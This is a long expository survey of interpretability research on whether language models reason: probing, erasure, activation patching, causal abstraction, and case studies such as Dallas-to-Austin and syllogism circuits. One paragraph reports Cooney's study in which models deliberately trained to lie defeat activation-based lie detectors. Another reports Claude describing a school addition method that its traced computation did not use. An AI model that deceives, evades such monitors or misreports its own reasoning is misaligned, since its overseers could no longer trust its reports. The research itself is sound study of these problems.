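The probes did worse than they would have by guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have got only about 18% right, since it would have been wrong about the negation whenever it was right about the original. So "not" had some effect on these probes' answers, but it didn't reliably reverse them as it reverses the truth of a statement. Even after extra training that included the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies, the probes remained far less accurate on negated sentences than on ordinary ones.

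Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that matched truth in the training sentences, such as "true and contains no negation". More varied training sentences could rule out that feature. Ruling out "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online" is much harder, because researchers can only train a probe on statements whose truth is already settled.

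Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem by not using labels at all. Their method takes a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p₊ and p₋ that add up to about 1 without both being near one half. It does this by minimising

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

This formula has no term for truth. A probe that gives 1 to every ordinary sentence and 0 to every negated one gets a perfect score of zero, and Levinstein and Herrmann found a probe that came close to doing this. At the last layer, it gave ordinary sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each were true. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, even though they had adjusted the activations in the way Burns and colleagues recommend to hide which sentences contained a negation. Burns and colleagues had often reported more than 80%, but mostly with longer and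 more structured examples.

A probe that always distinguished true statements from false ones might still not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man could make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's predictions, but those forecasts wouldn't be what the uncle believes. The uncle would still act on his own beliefs and buy the wrong stocks.

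Later researchers have dealt with the original failure on negation fairly well. *Truth is Universal* set out to fix it and reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. So the failure was a fault in particular probes, and doesn't show that there was nothing to find. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) proposes a harder test, in which researchers put a premise before the statement and check whether the probe's output changes sensibly when they negate the premise.

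In an experiment described by Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark (2023) went beyond probing. They asked a model whether a statement was true, changed the part of the activation that seemed to mark it as true or false, and looked at the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". If editing this part systematically makes the answers worse, the model was probably using it. But Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against a single representation of truth.

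The hardest test so far uses models deliberately trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) made 13 such models and checked in their chains of thought that they believed the opposite of what they said. He compared four lie detectors on these models and on 31 others, with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, that lied only because a prompt gave them a reason to. Two of the detectors were probes on activations, and a third used the probabilities of the model's answers. The median balanced accuracy of these three detectors was between 0.81 and 0.85 on the prompted lies but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained liars. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so 0.50 is chance level.

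The fourth detector, which read the chain of thought, still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had picked models whose beliefs were visible there. He concludes that none of these detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes. That seems right, and it also means that good results on prompted lies are weak evidence that a detector will work on a model whose training has given it a reason to hide something.

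### Erasing a property

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs some information is to take it away. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called their version *Amnesic Probing*, because it makes the model forget one property. Lasri and colleagues used it on BERT:

1. Train a linear probe for number, with weights θ.
2. Remove from every activation r whatever the probe was reading, by computing r′ = r − (θ · r / ‖θ‖²) θ.
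3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove what *it* reads. Repeat until no linear probe can extract number.
4. Let the model carry on from the altered activations and see how often it prefers the wrong verb.

An activation with two numbers illustrates the second step. If θ = (3, 4) and r = (2, 1), then θ · r = 10 and ‖θ‖² = 25, so r′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's total is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The total is also zero for every other activation, so the probe can no longer tell singular from plural.

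By erasing grammatical number at different layers, Lasri and colleagues also traced how it moves through BERT. They found that it passes from the noun to its verb between the third and eighth of BERT's twelve layers, mostly through other words in the sentence. A probe alone could not have shown this, because it can detect number at a word even if BERT never uses it there.

Even if erasure harms the model's choice of verb, the loss of grammatical number may not be the cause. The erased directions may also have carried other information, so researchers need to check that removing as many random directions does less damage. Erasure may also create an activation that the model never normally produces. If plural subjects have positive values along some direction and singular subjects have negative ones, erasure sets the value to zero for every subject. The model may then choose verbs badly because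 it was never trained on subjects that are neither singular nor plural.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model does not use a state because removing it changes nothing. This kind of erasure may remove only what a linear probe can read, while the model also stores the information in a more complicated form. Or the rest of the network may compensate, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the Hydra effect. When they disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss.

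A hospital that runs on mains power can keep its lights on when the mains supply is cut, because an emergency generator starts. Similarly, a network may keep working after researchers remove something it was using, because later components compensate. Researchers can test for this by checking whether those components contribute more after the change than before, or by removing the suspected backup at the same time.

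### Swapping states between sentences

Swapping activations, which researchers call an interchange intervention or activation patching, avoids some of the problems with erasure because the new value comes from a real sentence. Researchers run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save the activation at "keys". Then they run it on "The key to the cabinet" and replace the activation at "key" with the saved one. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", something in the saved activation affects which verb the model predicts.

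A whole activation contains much more than grammatical number, so the choice of sentences matters. If the first sentence were "The dogs in the garden", the swap would also change what the sentence was about. To isolate the state that carries number, researchers swap only part of the activation, often along a single direction chosen by a computer search because it gives the expected results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a search can go wrong.

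A network with three units is enough to see the problem. As before, n is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one:

- a = n
- b = n
- c = 0, whatever the subject is

The network's preference for "are" over "is" equals 2a + 4c, where a and c are the activations of two units. In every ordinary sentence c is zero, so the preference depends only on a, though c would affect the verb if it were active. A third unit, b, matches the subject's number but has no effect on the verb.

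Now take a singular sentence, where a = −1, b = −1 and c = 0, and swap in a value from a plural sentence. Swapping only b does nothing, because nothing depends on it. Swapping only c does nothing either, because it is zero in both sentences. But suppose the search picks the direction that combines b and c equally. The swap then gives b + c its plural value, which is +1, and leaves b − c at its singular value, which is −1. The only solution is b = 0 and c = 1, so the preference is

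2 × (−1) + 4 × 1 = +2

This is exactly the preference the network has when given a real plural sentence. But the edit produced it by activating unit c, which is never active in an ordinary sentence, and left unit a, the only one that normally matters, at its singular value. Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion", because the experiment only appears to have found where the network keeps the subject's number.

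*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. It also attributes the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how they trained and evaluated their searches. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises.

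The three-unit network shows that the illusion is possible, but not how often it occurs in searches of real models, which depends on the model, the examples and the search method. At the least, researchers should report whether a direction still has its effect on sentences not used in the search, and whether the edit activates anything that is normally inactive. Using values from real sentences does not rule this out, because b = 0 and c = 1 never occur together in this network even though the value of b + c came from a real sentence.

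The same worry applies more strongly to steering, in which researchers push the output in some direction by adding a chosen list of numbers, often multiplied by a large factor, to an activation. Adding 1 to c would make our network prefer "are" after any singular subject. That makes c a "control handle" for the verb, even though the network never uses c to choose the verb.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

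A swap tests one state at a time. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about a whole procedure. In one task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, there are two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A network might solve it like this:

1. Set B₁ to 1 if the first two shapes are the same, and to 0 if they are different.
2. Set B₂ in the same way for the last two shapes.
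3. Answer "yes" if B₁ = B₂, and "no" otherwise.

A second algorithm could compute B₁ and then the answer, without computing B₂ separately. The two algorithms give the same answer for every set of shapes, so no test of ordinary behaviour can tell them apart. But they allow different interventions, because only the first has a B₂ to change.

Suppose the input is two squares, a circle and a star. On the first algorithm, B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so the answer is "no". Now we replace the network state that supposedly corresponds to B₂ with the one from a run in which the last two shapes were both triangles. The algorithm answers "yes" when B₂ is changed to 1, so the network should also answer "yes". If the replacement comes from a run that ended with a moon and a cross, B₂ is still 0 and the answer should stay "no".

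Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. Lᵢ is the network after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. For every intervention that ω covers, intervening on the network and translating its final values must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In the version that matters here, each variable in the algorithm must also correspond to a separate part of the network.

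Geiger and colleagues describe a small network, with weights chosen by hand, in which the translation is easy. The numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two shapes. One unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, the units are 0 and 2. When the shapes are the same, both units are 0. So τ sets B₁ to 1 if the two units are equal, and to 0 otherwise.

Networks that learn the task from examples are harder to match to the algorithm. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues could not match B₁ and B₂ to separate groups of units in a trained network, but succeeded after they *rotated* the activations, or described the same numbers along a different set of axes. A computer search looks for the rotation that makes the most swaps come out as the algorithm predicts. Researchers then report the proportion of swaps that match the predictions on new examples,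 called interchange intervention accuracy. A perfect score on a sample of swaps is evidence that the formal condition holds, but does not prove it. Because the search selects how the algorithm's variables are matched to the activations, a high score may also result more from the search than from how the network works.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how serious this problem can be. A rotation is a linear map, meaning that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear map. Sutter and colleagues prove that if we allow any reversible map, *every* network matches *every* algorithm for the task, provided that:

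- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output;
- the network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third conditions. Because each activation identifies the input, a complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm for that input. Because every output can be produced by some activation, the map can turn a change in that variable into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm may therefore be in the map and not in the network. The conditions are idealised, though Sutter and colleagues argue that real models come close to them.

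Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested first works out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses this to choose a name. They tried to match it to four language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task in training. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched all four perfectly before training, when their weights were still random. The untrained models had not learned the task, so the map itself must have performed it.

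Sutter and colleagues found much the same on the task about pairs of shapes, using lists of numbers in place of shapes. With linear maps, the match got much worse at the third layer of a trained network, which seemed to show where in the network the algorithm's variables were. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer pointed to a location. Random networks reached more than 80%. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that researchers can find it. One algorithm, which copies the first item and works out the answer from there, stayed at about 50% with either kind of map, probably because even the non-linear map was not powerful enough.

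Linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it does not. Hewitt and Liang raised the same problem for probes, and intervening on the network does not solve it.

One response is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports this. As the largest language model learned to complete the sentences about Juana and Kristi, the linear match improved roughly in step, whereas the most complicated map matched nearly perfectly throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify their intuition that this supports linear maps, and even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task. Geiger and colleagues report that some small networks store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, although they knew of no non-linear variable found in a pretrained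 large language model. Allowing only linear maps therefore seems a reasonable bet about how language models store information, but finding a match does not prove that they store it linearly.

Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted map is enough for a network to *implement* an algorithm, because we could in principle use the map to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do in situations we have not yet observed. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by using the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also be able to solve it with arrows. If she can't, the state we took to represent "the same" represents at most sameness among shapes and faces.

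The same standard can separate a useful map from an overfitted one. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and the match was poor when they tested it on sentences with completely different names. Tests on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed the problem. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and others (2025), in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

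This answer makes "implements" a very weak word. If nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm that gives the right answers, we learn little more from knowing that a model implements one than from knowing that it gives those answers. Someone who holds a process definition of reasoning needs the stronger claim that the algorithm explains what the model does with new inputs. That claim can be true to different degrees. A map might work for new names but fail for new sentence structures, so researchers have to say which kinds of new input they tested.

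The choice of algorithm raises the disjunction problem again, because we can redescribe an apparent mistake as correct. If a network solves the task with shapes but treats one pair of different shapes as the same, we could say that it follows the simple algorithm and misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly follows a longer algorithm that includes this exception. Geiger and colleagues think we may have good reason to prefer the simple algorithm even though it fits less exactly, for example because simpler algorithms tend to predict more, or because the larger system treats the network's answer for that pair as an error and tends to correct it.

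## What has been found inside models that solve reasoning problems

A good test case for an intervention has an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers can then change that step inside the model and predict what the answer should become.

### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

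Individual units in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They traced which features affected which in the copy, and from this hypothesised that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

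They then tested the hypothesis on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prompt the model to say a capital, it continued with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

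A memorised sentence about Dallas would not lead to "Sacramento". The model's internal state for Texas carries the right information, and changing it has the effect its content predicts, so it seems to pass Harding's tests for information and use. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, so the steps are only part of how the model reaches "Austin". They got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, but don't claim that they are typical.

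The result rules out a single lookup table from questions to answers, but it is consistent with two smaller tables, one from cities to states and one from states to capitals. To answer five questions about the state that contains each of 1,000 cities, a model would need 5,000 entries in a single table. With two tables, it would need 1,000 entries for the cities and 250 for the fifty states. The two tables also give the right answers for a new city once the model learns which state the city is in.

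Each step is still content-specific, because only a stored fact about Texas leads to Austin. The way the steps fit together is more general, since California can replace Texas. This is some evidence that the model meets Buckner's lower bound for inference, which excludes pure memorisation. It isn't evidence that the model applies a logical rule, because the task doesn't need one. No experiment of this kind could show that the model meets Boghossian's Taking Condition, which requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion.

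### Following a chain of assignments

There is better evidence of a general procedure in a much smaller model. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights only on short programs. Large language models also use the transformer design, which has layers and attention. A simplified program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k", "b = j" and "w = j", and then ask for the value of w. The model has to trace w to j, j to k, and k to 2, while ignoring b. The real programs had sixteen assignments, and reaching the answer took between one and four steps.

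The model's accuracy rose in two jumps:

- For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a number. It was right about 12% of the time, close to chance for ten digits.
- Its accuracy then jumped to 56%. It had learned to give the number on the first line of the program, or sometimes the second. This often worked because the procedure that generated the programs tended to put the starting values of long chains near the top.
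- After about 14,000 steps, its accuracy began to rise again, and it ended above 99.9% on 49,000 new programs, which means fewer than 49 mistakes.

Wu and colleagues traced the number through the trained model by changing it at the start of a chain, then copying activations from the model's run on the changed program into its run on the original, one place at a time. When the answer was not near the top of the program, the number moved along the correct chain from one assignment to the next through successive layers. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions, took part in the second and third steps. This suggests that the model repeats a procedure instead of learning each step separately.

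The model also represents variables' names separately from their values. Wu and colleagues found one small part of the activation that carried a variable's value and another that carried its name. Swapping only the value part had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time.

The early shortcut persisted. When the answer is on the first line and the chain has several steps, the model moves the number almost directly to the end of the program in its earliest layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the shortcut and overrides it only when necessary. The same model therefore follows the chain for some programs but not others, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

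Both procedures are non-content-specific. "Give the number on the first line" works the same way for every letter and digit, just as the earlier program copied the noun after "are" without checking for "all" or "no". Only the general mechanism responds to how the assignments connect. It is also the best candidate so far for what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a bare inferential transition, because names and values behave like separate parts of a representation, and going from "w = j" and "j = 2" to "w = 2" is a logical step whatever the letters stand for. Taken literally, Lawrence and Maasch's demand for exact rules would exclude the model because of its few mistakes, and would also exclude people.

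The explanation is incomplete, because in programs that needed four steps, the swaps could not trace the number past the second assignment, even though the model still answered correctly. The mechanism also works through successive layers, so it would presumably run out of them on a long enough chain.

### A circuit for syllogisms

A model trained on ordinary text might also have learned a procedure that works for any content. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for one in GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019 with 345 million weights. They gave it unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and counted its answer as correct if it rated "C" more likely than "B". GPT-2 Medium was correct on 67% of arguments of this form, compared with 50% for guessing.

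Swaps revealed a roundabout mechanism:

1. Early attention heads recognise "all A are" from the first premise and push the model towards repeating "B".
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A further head uses this to suppress B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it overtakes B.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the output of every attention head outside this circuit with its average value. The circuit alone restored the model's full performance on arguments about letters, and it also worked when numbers replaced the letters and when "each" replaced "all". Removing the circuit lowered the model's performance.

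For arguments about real things, the circuit was still necessary. On its own, it recovered much of the model's performance when the premises were true, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", but not when they were false, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Other heads, which Kim and colleagues think carry knowledge about the world, also affect these answers.

A further test changed only the subject of the argument, which should not affect whether C is a better answer than B. With letters, the average effect was close to zero. With real words, the log of the ratio between the two probabilities fell by 0.66 on average, roughly halving the ratio, though the effect varied widely.

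People's knowledge of the world also interferes with their logic, so this alone doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium fails to reason. A more serious problem is that suppressing the repeated term is not a logical rule. "All A are B. Some B are C" also repeats B, but it does not follow that all A are C. A circuit that only suppressed repeated terms would still favour C.

The model's failures on other valid arguments support the same conclusion. Given "All C are B. No A are B", it follows that no A are C, but the model preferred C in only 4% of arguments of this form. Copying the second premise would produce the wrong answer, "B". The circuit was necessary and sufficient in all four forms where the model was right at least 60% of the time, and none of those forms contains "no" or "not". Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanism transfers between kinds of argument but does not involve abstract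 logical rules, which seems right. The mechanism counts as non-content-specific computation when the terms are letters, but it is not a bare inferential transition and does not apply a specified logical rule exactly.

### Arithmetic with narrow rules

Some researchers doubt that language models have general procedures even for arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. For example, one unit promotes the answers "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classified it as responding to results between 4 and 6 and to results that fit the pattern 005. A unit like this cannot add, but many together might favour the right answer.

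Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model works along two paths at once:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92.
- The other path works out the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, which is the correct answer. This works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

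When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but they found no sign of it in their trace of the calculation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The explanation came after the answer, so this case does not show whether steps written before an answer help to produce it.

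The 2025 work confirms that models use narrow rules, but also shows that they can reuse them in surprising places. The feature for "6 plus 9" is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume came out in 1960, so the correct year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

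The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", it computes 9 but answers 27, because other features indicate that the calculation isn't finished. The rules work together in an organised way, so "bag" is a misleading word for this model. Lindsey and colleagues examined a different model with different methods, so their findings don't correct the earlier study's results.

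Whether these steps are content-specific depends on what we count as content. The rule for 6 and 9 does not apply to 7 and 8, but it works the same way for minutes, years and plain numbers. People who add by the school method also rely on a memorised table of one-digit sums, so having such a table can't disqualify a system from reasoning. The model probably meets Buckner's lower bound here, but a path that only estimates the sum does not apply the rules of addition exactly.

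### States that many processes can read

Most of the examples so far concern one state and one kind of answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether some states are available for many purposes at once. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated important experiments on other Anthropic models.

They looked for states that the model could put into words. For each word or fragment in the model's vocabulary, they found the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to write it, either immediately or later in the text. They did this by computing

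J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one, and the derivative measures how much a small change in h changes h_final. J is this derivative averaged over a thousand pieces of text, to exclude directions that lead to a word only in one special context. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are those the activation disposes the model to say.

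For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This makes it less likely that the Dallas result was just a lucky example, although a sizeable minority of swaps failed.

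The direction for "ant" might already contain a little of the answer "6", so Gurnee and colleagues checked by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate step before it has computed the answer.

They also tested whether one state could serve many purposes. They made the same swap, from "France" to "China", in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the correct one for China. This was better than the average result in a larger test with sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, where the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present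 in the edited state.

These states do not control everything. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | None; the model carries on in Spanish |
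| Say whether the passage changes language | None; the model still notices an inserted French sentence |

The word "Spanish" was equally readable from the activations in all four tasks, but it affected only the first two. Results were similar across eight passages.

Line lengths gave a more extreme result. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the researchers could not read any numbers in this way. When they asked the model how long a line was, they could read numbers, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

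These directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, yet removing the ten strongest at each position, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Removing them hardly affected performance on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

### Is wide availability a stronger kind of use?

A state with a single effect is easy to call a mere relay, like the wire in a doorbell. It is harder to do so when one change to the state correctly changes the model's answers about a country's capital, language and continent, because the claim that the state stands for China then replaces three separate explanations. Yetman wanted a representation to unify explanations in this way, as a map does when it helps with every journey through a city. The result also suggests that the model can apply different operations to whatever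 country the state represents, which is evidence of non-content-specific computation.

But a state can guide behaviour without being widely available. An internal state tracks line length well enough for the model to break lines in the right place. It would be odd to deny that the model uses this information merely because it can't report it from that state, since people also use information they can't report.

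The model had "Spanish" available while it continued the passage but did not use it for that task. This supports Harding's view that use is relative to a task, even for the widely available states that seem most like Yetman's map.

The result is also partly circular. Gurnee and colleagues selected these directions for their effect on what the model writes, so it is not surprising that the model can report them. It is more informative that the same directions also affect intermediate steps the model does not write out. They concede that their method treats a state as a loose collection of concepts. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present, but not how the model connects them. A bare inferential transition requires representations with parts in a definite arrangement, so these results do not establish that the model makes one.

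The idea of a shared workspace comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they sent Anthropic queries while the work was in progress, and that some of these led to changes. This outside scrutiny is useful, but Anthropic still ran the experiments on its own models. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences, and an independent article, *J-Space*, concludes that the results don't settle the matter. For someone who thinks that only a conscious subject can use a representation, it therefore remains an open question whether these models do.

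### Grading the evidence

Since one model can contain both shortcuts and general procedures, asking whether it "really" understands is too crude. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose that we ask which mechanism handles a given task and how sophisticated that mechanism is. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers:

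- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. Their example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that explains them.

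Mechanisms below these tiers, such as repeating a memorised phrase, involve no understanding at all. Applied to the experiments above, the scale gives roughly these grades:

| Finding | Grade | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas to Austin | State of the world | The model links stored facts and needs no principle |
| Chains of assignments | Principled | A shortcut handles some of the programs |
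| Syllogisms about letters | Partly principled | The mechanism fails on most forms with "no" or "not" |
| 36 + 59 | Partly principled | The general method relies on many memorised sums |
| France to China | Conceptual, with some facts about the world | Fewer than half the swaps in the larger test worked at normal strength |

Some of the evidence for the lowest tier is weaker than it looks. Beckmann and Queloz cite an experiment in which researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model produced the sentence "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This shows that the feature can control the output, but not what the feature does at normal values. The swaps between Texas and California are better evidence, although some swaps in which the replacement was not an American state also needed unusually strong edits.

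The scale also measures understanding, which isn't quite the same as reasoning. A system could have excellent concepts and still move between them by association. The grades are most useful for describing a model that follows a principle on one problem and uses a shortcut on the next, without forcing a choice between the two. Beckmann and Queloz point out that this matters for trust, because the mechanism that produced a right answer on one problem may not be the one that handles another.

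### How far this applies to the systems of 2026

The tiny network that follows assignments was never trained on ordinary sentences. It proves that a transformer can learn a general procedure without anyone designing one into it, but it doesn't show that any chatbot has learned one.

The syllogism circuit only partly carries over to other models. Kim and colleagues found a compatible pattern in Llama 3.2, a newer model with a billion weights, but two small Qwen 2.5 models suppressed the repeated term at a different point in the text. The Qwen models answered correctly about 90% of the time even when the premises were false, so world knowledge may interfere less in better models. However, the larger versions of GPT-2 used more heads, and in more complicated ways. We therefore can't assume that a current system uses the same circuit.

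The evidence for hidden intermediate steps is the most likely to apply to newer models. It first came from a single question put to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A systematic test then found such steps in three models from the next major generation, two of them much more capable than Haiku. It would be surprising if newer models had stopped computing them.

But the questions in these experiments were easy by current standards. None of the experiments examined the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, or used a task nearly as hard. The longest calculation that Gurnee and colleagues traced was (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, for which Claude Opus 4.5 computed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers.

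Gurnee and colleagues also admit that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the widely available states, so researchers have to rerun the experiment to learn how a new model handles a new kind of problem.

Current systems also do much of their work in writing. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the widely available states from Claude Sonnet 4.5, its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They think the written steps hold results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations. If so, a circuit within a single pass through the layers can explain only part of how a model reaches an answer after writing thousands of words.

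## Whether a model uses the reasoning it writes down

Suppose there are five cups in a row with a ball under cup 1. Someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 4 and 5. A model asked where the ball ends up might write its position after each swap, "3, 4, 4, 5", and then correctly answer "cup 5". If we say that the model used these written steps, we could mean three things:

1. Writing something before answering makes the right answer more likely.
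2. These particular words affect the answer, so other words in their place would lead to a different one.
3. The words affect the answer because of what they mean. A "3" leads to the answer that would be right if the ball were under cup 3.

Writing out reasoning steps could improve a model's answers even if the model followed none of those steps, so better answers alone don't show that it followed them.

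### Why writing helps at all

A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps, however long the question is. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a very wide network can solve in a fixed number of steps. Following a ball through a list of swaps of any length is almost certainly outside this class, although this depends on a conjecture that mathematicians believe but haven't proved.

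The task becomes easy if the model writes down the ball's position after every swap. Each pass then only has to read the last position, find the next swap and write the new position. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps replace the extra layers a transformer would otherwise need for inherently serial problems.

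These proofs describe what idealised transformers could do with the right weights, which training may not find. They also cover inputs of every length, so they don't establish when a real model has to start writing. A model could combine a thousand swaps in only ten rounds by combining them in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, so a model with sixty layers might do it without writing anything. Still, the theory gives a good reason to expect that a model will need the text more when a problem requires more successive steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also cite a study by Dziri and colleagues in which GPT-4 did worse on problems that needed longer sequences of steps.

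### Dots in place of words

A row of dots contains no information about the problem, but the model computes activations at each dot, as it does at any other token, and these are available at later positions. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether this extra computation is useful on its own. They trained a small transformer, with 34 million weights, to say whether a list contains three items whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in each position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items meet this condition, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. The model could use each dot to add up one pair of items and check whether any third item completes the sum.

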